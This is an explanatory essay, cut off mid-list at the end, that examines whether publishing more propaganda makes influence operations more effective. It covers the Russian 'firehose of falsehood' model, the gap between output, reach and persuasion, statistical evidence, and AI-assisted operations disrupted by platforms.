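# Does the volume of propaganda change the outcome of influence operations?

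## What does it mean for volume to change an outcome?

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a target audience thinks, discusses or does. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) includes advertisers, politicians, activists and celebrities among the people who run such operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the covert kind more narrowly, as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Propaganda is the material an operation publishes. A sponsor picks these messages because they help a cause, whether they are true, half true or false.

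The volume of a propaganda campaign is the number of posts, articles, videos or comments it produces. Many operations publish in bulk. Troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, can fill a comment section, and bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software, can post around the clock. In the "firehose of falsehood" model, a well-known account of Russian propaganda, high volume is a strength. Publishing ten times as much may still not help a sponsor, because several steps lie between publishing a post and changing someone's mind.

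### States and hired firms

States get most of the attention. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and also to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Democracies run covert campaigns too. Yadav and colleagues recount that the US government hired a British public relations firm, Bell Pottinger, for $540 million to run one in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

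Many businesses now sell influence to governments, parties and companies, as Bell Pottinger did. *Disinformation-for-hire*, from the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), reports that more than 65 have emerged since 2018, in 48 countries. Some work for commercial clients. Roberts (2019), in *Disinformation for Hire*, reported that a company could pay Russian operatives a small fee to boost the company's image or smear a competitor. Others have close ties to a state. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) discusses GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose internal documents revealed extensive AI-enabled operations aimed at Western social media.

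The difference between state and commercial campaigns matters when judging results. A state may want something diffuse, such as less trust in a rival government, while a company may only want a competitor to lose customers. A hired firm also wants its next contract, which gives it a reason to advertise large numbers and famous victories. Undercover reporters recorded one such firm, Team Jorge, claiming to have worked on dozens of presidential elections. According to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, the reporters verified that the group could get into the messaging accounts of political targets and run campaigns through fake accounts, but this doesn't establish that it changed votes.

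State services are also tempted to count what is easy to count. Hoyle and Šlerka (2024), in *Cause for concern*, quote Stanislav Levchenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, on how officers judged their own work. He said the number of articles by a recruited journalist was simple to measure, but he did not think anyone could credit the growth of the European peace movement to the KGB alone, even though it had been extensively involved.

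### From output to effect

Four quantities form a chain. Output is what the operators publish. Reach is the number of real people in whose feed, screen or search results the content appears. Dose is how many times one person meets the message. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. The last three fit into a simple formula:

average change in the audience = share of the audience reached × average change that the dose produces in the people reached

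More posts can change the outcome only if they reach a larger share of the audience, or if they expose people to more propaganda and that added exposure changes them more.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied the same reasoning to vaccine stories on Facebook in early 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their randomised experiments, in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 stories and then said whether they intended to get vaccinated. The researchers used the answers to predict how 13,206 widely viewed links would affect vaccination intentions, and combined each prediction with Facebook's viewing figures. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered intentions more per view, but they drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's news summary, *Study*,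 flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, many of them from mainstream outlets.

The formula roughly reproduces the smaller figure. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so the 8.7 million views of flagged links can have reached at most 3.7% of them. False claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by about 1.5 points among people who saw them, and 3.7% of 1.5 is a little under 0.06. (Both totals are extrapolations from a survey about intentions. They are not counts of people who skipped the injection.)

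Reach matters more than persuasiveness in that case, and arguably it usually does. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than an ordinary item, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore tends to persuade more people than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

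Economists also run the calculation backwards, starting from an observed change and dividing by exposure to estimate how persuasive a message was. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, uses this version:

f = (y_t − y_c) / (r × (e_t − e_c)) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here f is the persuasion rate, y_t − y_c is the difference in the share of people donating between the treated and untreated groups, e_t − e_c is the difference in their exposure, and r is an assumed level of reach. The last factor adjusts for y_0, the share who would have donated anyway, so that f covers only people who could still be persuaded. Because r is in the denominator, a tenfold uncertainty in reach makes the persuasion rate uncertain by the same factor. The implied rate is about 9.45% if r is 0.1 and just under 1% if r is 1.

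Any step between producing content and changing an outcome can fail. Content may never spread beyond the accounts that posted it. In 2026 OpenAI placed a cluster of accounts it named "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content travels, because the activity stayed on one platform with no evidence of spreading. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, so cheap production doesn't remove the main expense.

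A view is also weak evidence that a message influenced someone. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) observe in *Maps Without Destinations* that a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Repeated exposure may also push people in opposite directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health has described an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support measures against climate change, while people with a favourable view became more likely to support them. The average change across both groups could be near zero even though many individuals' support had changed.

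The formula leaves out, among other things, that people talk to each other. Research going back to the 1940s found that media influence travels largely through opinion leaders and close social groups. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin conclude from this that a marginal story can matter if it reaches people who are already close to acting, while a widely shared one may have little effect. If the real target is one minister, the average change across the public is the wrong thing to calculate.

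### An invented example

In a made-up example, a campaign aimed at one million people publishes 10,000 posts. Each post gets 20 views from real people, for a total of 200,000 views. The operators then buy better software and publish 100,000 posts, but attention does not grow with output, so each post gets two views and the total is still 200,000.

The effect depends on how the views are distributed across people. Suppose support for a policy shifts by 0.5 percentage points among people who get one view, 0.8 points among those who get two, and 3 points among those who get twenty.

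| Posts | Views per post | Total views | Who gets them | Share reached | Change among those reached | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 200,000 people, once each | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 people, once each | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 people, twice each | 100% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
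| 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 people, 20 times each | 10% | 3 points | 0.3 points |

In the second row, output rises tenfold but views per post fall to a tenth, so total views and the average change stay the same. In the lower two rows, views per post stay at 20, so total views rise tenfold along with output. The average change rises only eightfold if the extra views are spread across the whole audience, and threefold if they go to the same tenth of it, because under these assumptions each further dose adds less than the one before. We therefore can't infer much from a tenfold rise in a real campaign's posts without knowing how views per post changed and who saw the posts.

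### Which outcome?

"Support for some policy" is only one of the things a sponsor might pay for. Others are quite different in kind:

- a belief, such as whether a vaccine contains a microchip
- an attitude, such as liking or disliking NATO
- a vote, or the decision to stay at home on election day
- the topic of conversation, whatever people conclude about it
- trust in a government, a newspaper or an election count
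- an official decision, such as a regulator's ruling
- a machine's answer, when someone puts a question to a chatbot or a search engine

The KGB's goals covered much of this list. Hoyle and Šlerka infer from former officers' accounts that the service sought press coverage and public debate of its stories, policy changes that suited Moscow, and gradually increasing confusion and distrust in Western countries. A campaign could fail at one of these goals and do well at another.

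Evidence about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for the next, and this is clearest with belief and behaviour. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* compared survey answers from the early part of the pandemic. People who had met more vaccine rumours found them more believable, but the direct link between exposure and willingness to get vaccinated was close to zero. These are correlations, and exposure may still have had some influence through belief, since people who found the rumours believable were less willing to be vaccinated. Experiments can test cause and effect more directly. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, researchers showed people false vaccine headlines once or several times to alter how accurate the headlines seemed. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between the conditions,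 which the researchers suggest may be because most participants had already made up their minds. Other experiments have found small declines, and *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average impact on intentions is small.

Research has also covered the outcomes and channels very unevenly. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reports on a review of 82 studies that compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not. About three quarters dealt with traditional mass media. Only one, on the Russian troll campaign around the 2016 US vote, examined a foreign government using social media to sway voters in a democratic election. None measured effects over weeks or months, and none directly compared one tactic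 with another. So as of 2020 there was hardly any direct evidence on whether publishing more works better than publishing less.

### Why engagement is not effect

Engagement means recorded reactions such as likes, shares and replies. It is easy to collect, but fake accounts can manufacture it. Engagement from real people is also hard to interpret, because people share things to mock them, and a reaction may depend more on who posted than on what the post contained. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI judged that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main driver of engagement, and that AI-generated content on its own was not the decisive factor.

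Advertising research has directly tested whether popular content is more persuasive. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, used data from field tests that randomly assigned people to watch either a product's video ad or a placebo ad for something else, then asked whether they intended to buy the product. The ads with more views raised purchase intent less. This may not hold for political messages, but it shows that a view count can't replace a measurement of persuasion.

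None of these counts includes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign. The campaign to sell the Iraq war shows how hard that is to establish. President George W. Bush and three senior officials claimed on at least 532 occasions that Saddam Hussein had or sought weapons of mass destruction or had ties to al-Qaeda. Thousands of news stories spread the claims further, and by April 2003 77% of Americans supported the invasion. Even with such large output and reach, Yadav and colleagues think it is hard to say whether the invasion would have happened without the campaign.

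A baseline helps, but it isn't enough to show what caused a change in opinion. The share of French people with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 25% to 35% over two years in the 1960s, while the KGB was active in France. Over roughly the same period, favourable opinions of the United States fell from 52% to 22%, partly because of the Vietnam War. The polls can't separate any effect of the KGB's work from the effect of the war. The historian Christopher Andrew, whom Hoyle and Šlerka cite, thought the KGB may have had some influence on French opinion but doubtless not a decisive one.

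Hoyle and Šlerka believe that Western commentators dismiss Kremlin campaigns too quickly. They treat it as a sign of impact when politicians, influencers or unaffiliated newspapers repeat a story the Kremlin created. If a story would not have existed without the campaign, its appearance in a national newspaper is a change in the public conversation, which is one of the outcomes a sponsor may want. Such repetition is much weaker evidence of a change in belief, because politicians may repeat a story that suits a position they already hold.

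A message's net effect also depends on what it replaces. Somebody who reads a campaign's post might otherwise have read an opponent's argument, or nothing political at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that to get from the effect of one conversation with a persuasive chatbot to a net effect on society, researchers need to know what other persuasion the conversation displaced.

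### Reading the numbers

Experiments estimate the counterfactual by randomly assigning people to see a message or not and comparing the groups. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) did this with short partisan news items, while the comparison group saw an item on a topic such as grocery shopping.

In one experiment, 59% of the people who read about groceries wanted to break up at least one big technology company, compared with 53% of those who read Fox News-style articles opposing the idea. Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gap of six percentage points. Relative to the original 59%, that is a fall of about 10%, and a reader who confuses the two measures will misjudge the effect.

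Answers on an opinion scale have no natural unit, so researchers often measure changes in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. In another experiment, a Fox News article against legalising marijuana moved readers 0.139 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by opinion past five or six others.

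The estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.274. Loosely, this is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. More strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true effect. The article may have had almost no effect, or about twice the estimated effect. For an MSNBC article on the other side, the interval was −0.206 to 0.069, which includes zero, so the result was not statistically significant.

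Statistical power is a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends heavily on the number of participants, and it is a particular problem for studies of volume. Baum and colleagues tested whether two doses of partisan news, a week apart, have more effect than one. The relevant part of their experiment had 1,194 people split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. They found no reliable evidence that two doses had more effect than one. However, the interval for two doses of Fox ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of a single dose, so the result was consistent with anything from a strong backlash to a nearly sixfold effect. They calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a second Fox dose as strong as the first would have required 33,083 people with the original design, or 11,028 with a simpler one.

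A study that finds no significant effect has not necessarily shown that there is none. Suppose two studies of a campaign's influence on an election both find no significant effect on the vote. If the first has a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.2 percentage points, it has ruled out all but very small effects, though even a fifth of a point could matter in a very close race. If the second has an interval from −4 to 5 points, the campaign may have had no effect or one large enough to decide the election.

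## What does the "firehose of falsehood" model claim?

The best-known argument for publishing propaganda in bulk comes from *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), a short paper by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, social scientists at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. They tried to explain why Russian propaganda seemed to be doing well even though it broke the usual Western rules of persuasion, which stress truth, credibility and consistency. They focused mainly on the propaganda around Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the wars in Ukraine and Syria. The model's name refers to the large number of channels and messages, and to a "shameless willingness" to spread half-truths and inventions.

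### The four features

The model's first feature is high volume over many channels. Russian propaganda goes out as text, video, audio and pictures, through the state broadcaster RT, dozens of news sites that hide or play down their ties to Russia, and paid trolls. A former troll described 12-hour shifts with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each. Paul and Matthews connect this with research showing that people find a conclusion more convincing when several sources argue for it, especially with different arguments, because they assume that the sources have separate perspectives. When people don't care much about a topic, the number of arguments can matter more than their quality. People also trust sources who seem similar to themselves, which gives a troll a reason to pose as an ordinary local.

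The propaganda is also rapid, continuous and repetitive. Propagandists who don't check facts can publish before journalists who do, and first impressions are hard to change. Repetition makes a story familiar, and people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before (the illusory truth effect). Other people may also repeat the story. Ukrainian media repeated a false Russian story, that the EU planned to deny visas to young Ukrainian men, so often that Ukraine's general staff felt it had to post a rebuttal.

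The third feature is a lack of commitment to truth. Much of the material is accurate or partly accurate, but some is invented, such as a 2014 social media campaign about a chemical explosion in Louisiana that never happened. Paul and Matthews argue that people overloaded with information take shortcuts, and may trust a programme because it looks like the news, or a story because it contains a lot of detail. People also forget where they heard things, so a claim from a dubious source can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

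Finally, the propagandists show no commitment to consistency. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered several incompatible explanations. Paul and the former US ambassador William Courtney list three in RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive* (2016): a Ukrainian fighter jet was responsible, Ukrainian ground forces had been aiming at Vladimir Putin's plane, or Ukrainian air traffic controllers had forced the airliner to fly over a war zone.

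The psychological support seems weakest for the model's claim about inconsistency. Paul and Matthews accept that conflicting messages from the same source can be less persuasive when people scrutinise them. They argue that audiences may forgive a change of story if there seems to be a good reason for it, and that varied sources and a professional appearance can make up for some lost credibility. They were unsure whether this would protect a single prominent person such as Putin, who first denied and later admitted that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian.

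Inconsistency can also reduce repetition, because an operation that spreads three explanations for a crash will repeat each one less often than if it had picked one. But all three stories about Flight 17 blamed Ukraine, so an audience could hear the same conclusion many times even though the details conflicted.

### Taking the volume argument apart

Paul and Matthews conclude that, if nothing else differs, a message persuades better when it is "received in greater volume and from more sources". The word "received" makes this a claim about dose rather than output. It also combines ideas that can be tested separately, and the authors add a further one about crowding out other messages:

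| Claim | What the audience has to experience | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many sources persuade more than one | The same conclusion from several people who seem independent | Vary the number of sources while keeping the number of messages fixed |
| Repetition breeds belief | The same statement more than once | Vary how often people see a statement, then ask whether it is true |
| The first account sticks | One version before any other | Swap the order of two conflicting accounts |
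| Volume drowns out competitors | Less of the competing message | Check whether people see, or can find, less of the other information |

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and a sponsor would spend money differently depending on which is true. If the number of apparent sources matters most, a thousand posts from one account are much less effective than one post from each of a thousand accounts. If repetition matters most, the operators need to reach the same people repeatedly, because reaching new people once each does little. Posts that arrive a day after the accurate report get no benefit from first impressions, however many there are.

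Drowning out differs from the model's other mechanisms because it could work even if nobody believes the propaganda. Paul and Matthews suggest that high volume can use up an audience's attention or overwhelm a competing message with disagreement. They cite psychological research for their claims about sources, repetition and first impressions, but none for this one. They also say, without citing evidence, that using more channels makes an audience more likely to encounter the message.

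### What kind of evidence did they have?

Paul and Matthews call their work a "concise, but not exhaustive" review of research on influence and persuasion. They combined it with descriptions of Russian practice, largely from journalists and think tanks. The psychological studies cover a wide range of situations, including consumer choices, urban legends and simulated court cases. Their main references on the effect of using multiple sources date from 1981 and 1987, before the web existed. The age of those experiments may not matter much, since people probably still judge sources in similar ways. But laboratory experimenters make sure that participants see the messages, while social media users may scroll past them or never receive them.

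The paper reports no measurement of any Russian campaign's effect on its audience's beliefs or behaviour. The closest thing to a result is RT's own claim of more than a billion page views, which the paper repeats with the caution "if true".

Another problem is that the research took the success of Russian propaganda for granted and looked for an explanation. The question behind it was "Why does this work?", according to RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), a summary of a talk Paul gave that December. The literature on persuasion is large, and someone who believed the propaganda was failing could have found an explanation there too. For example, Paul and Matthews mention that people favour news that confirms what they already believe, which could be a reason for foreign propaganda to change few minds.

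The original paper is cautious. Its subtitle refers to why the model "might work", and the text says that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success" and that the model's features have "the potential to be highly effective". In later statements, Paul and his colleagues treated this plausible mechanism more like an established effect, although they had no new measurement of a campaign to support the change. Two months after the paper, Paul and Courtney wrote that the volume and variety of Russian media "has an effect", and supported this with the laboratory finding about multiple sources. In the December talk, Paul said that "volume is associated with persuasiveness". The U.S. Army's *Fact vs. Falsehood will impact the Operational Environment* describes a 2020 discussion in which Paul and a RAND colleague, Marek Posard, argued that the quantity of information often matters more than its quality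 in what people take to be true.

### Persuasion or confusion?

According to the 2016 paper, propaganda can also succeed by confusing people or obstructing truthful reporting, even if it persuades nobody of anything in particular. In the December talk, Paul compared the competing stories about Flight 17 to a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that aircraft release to confuse radar. If most sources seem untrustworthy, people may start to discount the reliable ones too.

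Matthews, Demus and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Defending Against Russia's Malign and Subversive Information Efforts in Europe*, listed this as one of three strategic objectives that they attributed to Russia. The other two were to advance specific foreign policy aims and to promote Russia's broader view of the world. They inferred these objectives from Russian actions and messages, and noted that Russian officials may not think about their work in these terms.

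Confusion is a reasonable goal for a propagandist, but it makes the model harder to test, because the propaganda has worked whether people believe it or believe nothing. To fix this, researchers would have to define confusion beforehand, for example as a rise in the share of people who say that nobody can know who shot down the plane, and then compare people who saw the propaganda with people who didn't.

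### What the invasion of Ukraine added

Paul returned to the subject a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Don't Sleep on Russian Information War Capabilities*, Demus and Paul (2022) thought that Russia's opening story, about freeing Ukrainians from drug-addicted Nazis, was too far from what foreign audiences already believed. They saw more success inside Russia, where state television had warned about Ukrainian Nazis for eight years. About 62% of Russians relied on it for news, and 58% of those polled at the start of the war approved of the invasion. Demus and Paul attributed the success inside Russia to people hearing the state's story first and then hearing it repeatedly.

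These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. The Kremlin was also restricting journalism and social media, so the figures can't separate the effect of hearing one story often from the effect of rarely hearing another. People may also have approved of the invasion for reasons unrelated to television.

Russia's failure abroad is more informative, because Demus and Paul describe Ukraine's campaign as high-volume and multi-platform too. If both sides published a lot, volume alone can't explain why Ukraine did better with foreign audiences. Demus and Paul say Russia failed because its story clashed with existing beliefs. The 2016 paper includes agreement with existing beliefs only as one item in a long list of psychological findings, but by 2022 it looked more like a condition that a campaign has to meet before volume can help.

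The model has held up well as a description of what Russia does. In a later report on Ukraine's response to wartime disinformation, RAND still called the Russian campaign high-volume and multichannel. But RAND's *Understanding Russian Subversion* acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about when and how far Russian subversion works.

### Did observers mistake activity for success?

Wilde (2024), in *From Panic to Policy*, argues that online media has made it too easy to confuse the volume of foreign manipulation attempts with their consequences. Wilde does not single out the RAND paper, but the objection applies to it. Investigators can easily count posts and fake accounts, as KGB officers counted articles, but they cannot easily count changed minds. Wilde also points out that the US military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results.

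The Kremlin may have made the same mistake about its own operations. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, Russian subversion in Ukraine achieved far less than reports to the Kremlin had suggested, and this overestimate contributed to a disastrous misjudgement of how Ukrainians would respond to the invasion.

Wilde goes further and suggests that people are much less impressionable than policymakers assume. That conclusion may be too strong, because Wilde also stresses that media effects are hard to measure, and an effect that is hard to measure isn't necessarily small. Hoyle and Šlerka argue for taking Kremlin campaigns seriously because stories about domestic grievances may succeed even if stories about the invasion have failed. They also cite Dennis Kux, who wrote in 1985 that the Soviet Union relied mainly on the cumulative effect of its operations over a long period, which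 a short study could miss. But a propagandist could defend any campaign that shows no results in the same way, so the cumulative effect needs its own evidence.

Some research has turned to narrower audiences. Santos Okholm (2025), in *Conditions of subversive reach*, notes recent doubts that Russian information warfare can persuade the general public, and studies how far Russian outlets reach fringe communities in Western Europe.

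### What did Paul and Matthews want governments to do?

They made five suggestions:

- Don't expect corrections to keep up, or in their phrase, don't fight the firehose with "the squirt gun of truth".
- Warn audiences in advance, by getting accurate information out first and by explaining how propagandists manipulate people.
- Work against the effect the propaganda is meant to have. If it aims to weaken support for defending NATO members, build up that support.
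- Compete, by putting out more persuasive information.
- Turn down the flow, through anything from enforcing platforms' terms of service to jamming and cyber operations during hostilities.

When a correction is unavoidable, they recommend repeating it and giving people an alternative account to replace the false one. Paul and Courtney later proposed, among other things, that the US State Department publish annual public reports naming propaganda outlets and fund independent groups such as the Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake.

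The advice to warn people early makes sense if they tend to keep believing the first account they hear, whatever the volume. The case for reducing the flow of propaganda is weaker if most of it goes unseen. Before the 2022 invasion, the United States tried something close to early warning when it publicised intelligence about Russian plans, and Hoyle and Šlerka believe this countered many Kremlin stories before they could spread. Wilde is more sceptical, arguing that official warnings about foreign propaganda can give the operators publicity in the target country and undeserved credit in Moscow. Wilde also cites research suggesting that alarm about manipulation may itself reduce people's faith in democracy.

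Paul and Matthews expected little from closing a single channel, because so many others would remain. The EU went further in 2022 and banned both RT and Sputnik, another state outlet. An Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysis cited by Hoyle and Šlerka found that traffic to websites of the state media group Rossiya Segodnya fell by 74% on average, and by as much as 90% in many countries. Governments can evidently reduce the reach of such sites, but we can't tell from a fall in traffic whether the sites had been persuading their visitors.

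## Does producing more content reach more people?

Propaganda often goes unseen after it is published. Investigators have documented campaigns that published thousands of items and drew hardly any viewers. Paul and Matthews assumed that a message sent through more channels is more likely to reach its audience, which seems plausible, but these campaigns show that publishing a lot of content doesn't guarantee an audience.

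### Why reach lags behind output

The usual explanation is limited attention. People have only so many minutes a day for reading and watching, so each post that somebody looks at displaces another. This is true, but on its own it explains less than one might expect. Suppose people look at a random selection of the available posts. Then

campaign's share of views = n / (n + m)

where n is the number of posts by the campaign and m is the number by everyone else. Under a hashtag that gets 100 other posts an hour, going from 10 campaign posts to 100 raises the campaign's share from 9% to 50%. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it only to 91%, because there is little left to take. On a whole platform with a million other posts, though, going from 100 to 1,000 raises the share from about 0.01% to 0.1%, which is almost exactly tenfold. A campaign that small is nowhere near using up the public's attention.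 If its reach stays flat anyway, something else is holding it down.

How many people a post reaches depends largely on the account's followers, because many platforms show posts to them first. New fake accounts start with no followers. Even if a campaign creates ten thousand accounts and has them follow each other, their only followers are the campaign's own accounts.

Even a post that arrives in a real person's feed may go unseen. *Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) traced links through the follower networks of Twitter and Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. The researchers counted users as exposed once someone they followed had shared the link, whether or not they noticed it. Users responded more to links whose position in the feed made them easier to find.

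That study dates from a time when many feeds showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank posts by how likely they are to hold a particular user's attention. Ranking can help a propagandist by showing strangers a video from an unknown account. But these systems tend to show a post to a few people first and to more only if those people react, so a hundred dull videos would each reach only a small audience.

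Volume also makes an operation easier to catch. When hundreds of accounts post the same video, investigators have a pattern to search for, and the platform can delete the accounts together, so the operation loses any followers they had gained. Using AI doesn't necessarily make an operation harder to catch. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network analysis company Graphika, describes a Russian operation, CopyCop, that ran nearly identical headlines on several of its fake news sites and sometimes left the AI prompt in the published article.

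Views are spread very unevenly across an operation's posts. OpenAI published figures for Stop News, a Russian operation that used an AI newsreader to address African audiences. The operation posted 56 videos on TikTok; the most popular got 63,300 views and the least popular got 87. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone shared them further or that the media cited them. Its main X account had 172 followers, and no post seems to have got more than four retweets.

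Finally, many people don't want this material, whoever makes it, and producing more won't reach those who scroll past politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), an essay on AI and the online information ecosystem, predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI is everywhere.

### The argument from exposure

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, by Ben Tappin, rests mainly on the premise that exposure varies between messages far more than persuasiveness does. Tappin therefore criticizes existing research, because most studies show people a message and measure how their attitudes change, which leaves out differences in exposure.

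Figures from other sources suggest that reach can vary far more than persuasiveness. In one of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, professional canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more, making it not quite twice as persuasive. By contrast, the most popular Stop News video on TikTok had more than 700 times as many views as the least popular.

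The premise is open to objection if the average message persuades almost nobody, because any message that works at all would then be "tens of times more persuasive than average". This may well be true of foreign propaganda. If a campaign's message has no effect or annoys people, a hundredfold increase in exposure won't help it.

Audience size and the effect on each viewer may also be related. Tucker found that video ads with more views did less to raise each viewer's interest in the product. If political messages behave the same way, a huge audience is less of an advantage than the view count suggests. The relationship would have to be very strong to cancel out a difference of several hundredfold. The argument doesn't cover operations aimed at one minister or a few dozen editors.

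I would expect a propagandist to like the essay for the wrong reason.

Publishing more content is only one way to try to reach more people, and often a poor one. Operators can also buy advertisements, comment under popular posts, hijack a busy hashtag or persuade someone with an audience to repeat the story. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* says that even a very persuasive AI may fail to reach its targets, because platforms and messaging services make users verify who they are. The typical conversation in that study also lasted 14 minutes, and people who aren't being paid may be unwilling to talk for that long.

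### Large campaigns and their audiences

Spamouflage is one of the largest known pro-China operations. Researchers have followed it since 2019, and in 2023 Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. It uses fake and probably hijacked accounts to post identical videos, images and text across large and small platforms. Google, which calls it Dragonbridge, reported in January 2023 that it had disrupted more than 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022. Most of the YouTube channels had no subscribers when Google removed them, and more than 80% of the videos had fewer than 100 views.

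The operators have since tried AI-generated news anchors and made-up American voters. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, mismatched lip movements and bad grammar often revealed that they were fake.

Spamouflage is one of nine operations using AI that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined. The other eight look like this:

| Operation | What it published | What its audience looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger (Russia) | Imitations of outlets such as Fox News and the *Washington Post* | Little engagement outside existing pro-Kremlin communities |
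| CopyCop (Russia) | More than 200 new websites in 2025 | Minimal engagement with its posts |
| Falsos Amigos (very likely China) | Rewritten Chinese state television articles on 11 sites and 16 social media accounts | No figures |
| Shadow Play (pro-China) | More than 4,500 videos on at least 30 YouTube channels | 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but no organic engagement |
| Sneer Review (likely China) | Large numbers of short posts and comments, in rounds that repeated weekly | No traction apart from artificial amplification |
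| Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Fake videos of officials, on four platforms | Mostly the network's own echo chamber |
| Operation Undercut (pro-Russia) | AI-made cartoons and videos on TikTok and X | The network's own accounts and a set of regular amplifiers |
| Celebrity impersonations (pro-India) | YouTube videos with fake celebrity voices | Rising view counts, but no matching likes or comments |

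Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has let influence operations produce more content faster, but that their ability to reach real people remains limited. The table mostly supports this, but Shadow Play is a possible exception because it averaged around 27,000 views per video. Some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts, so the operators may have bought the views too. But many real people may also have watched without reacting. A lack of likes is good evidence that a campaign failed to start a conversation, but weaker evidence that nobody saw it.

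The sample also has a selection problem because it includes only operations that researchers caught, and clumsy mass production is easy to catch. Careful operations with real audiences could be missing from it.

### Two operations in one report

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that relied less on bulk. Antoniuk (2026) summarises the Iranian one, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, in about a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

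The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. Comparing these comments with the articles is about as close to a controlled comparison as such cases allow, since the sponsor and the politics were the same. The comments relied on the operators' own accounts, while each article appeared in a publication that already had an audience. However, follower counts overstate how many people read any one article, and there is no figure for actual readers.

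The Russian operation "Dark Clark" set up a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what the center published seems to have been their own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

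Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

### The Breakout Scale

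Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. He wanted a way to compare operations while they were still running, when nobody could yet measure what they had done to anyone's beliefs. The six categories are:

- **One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
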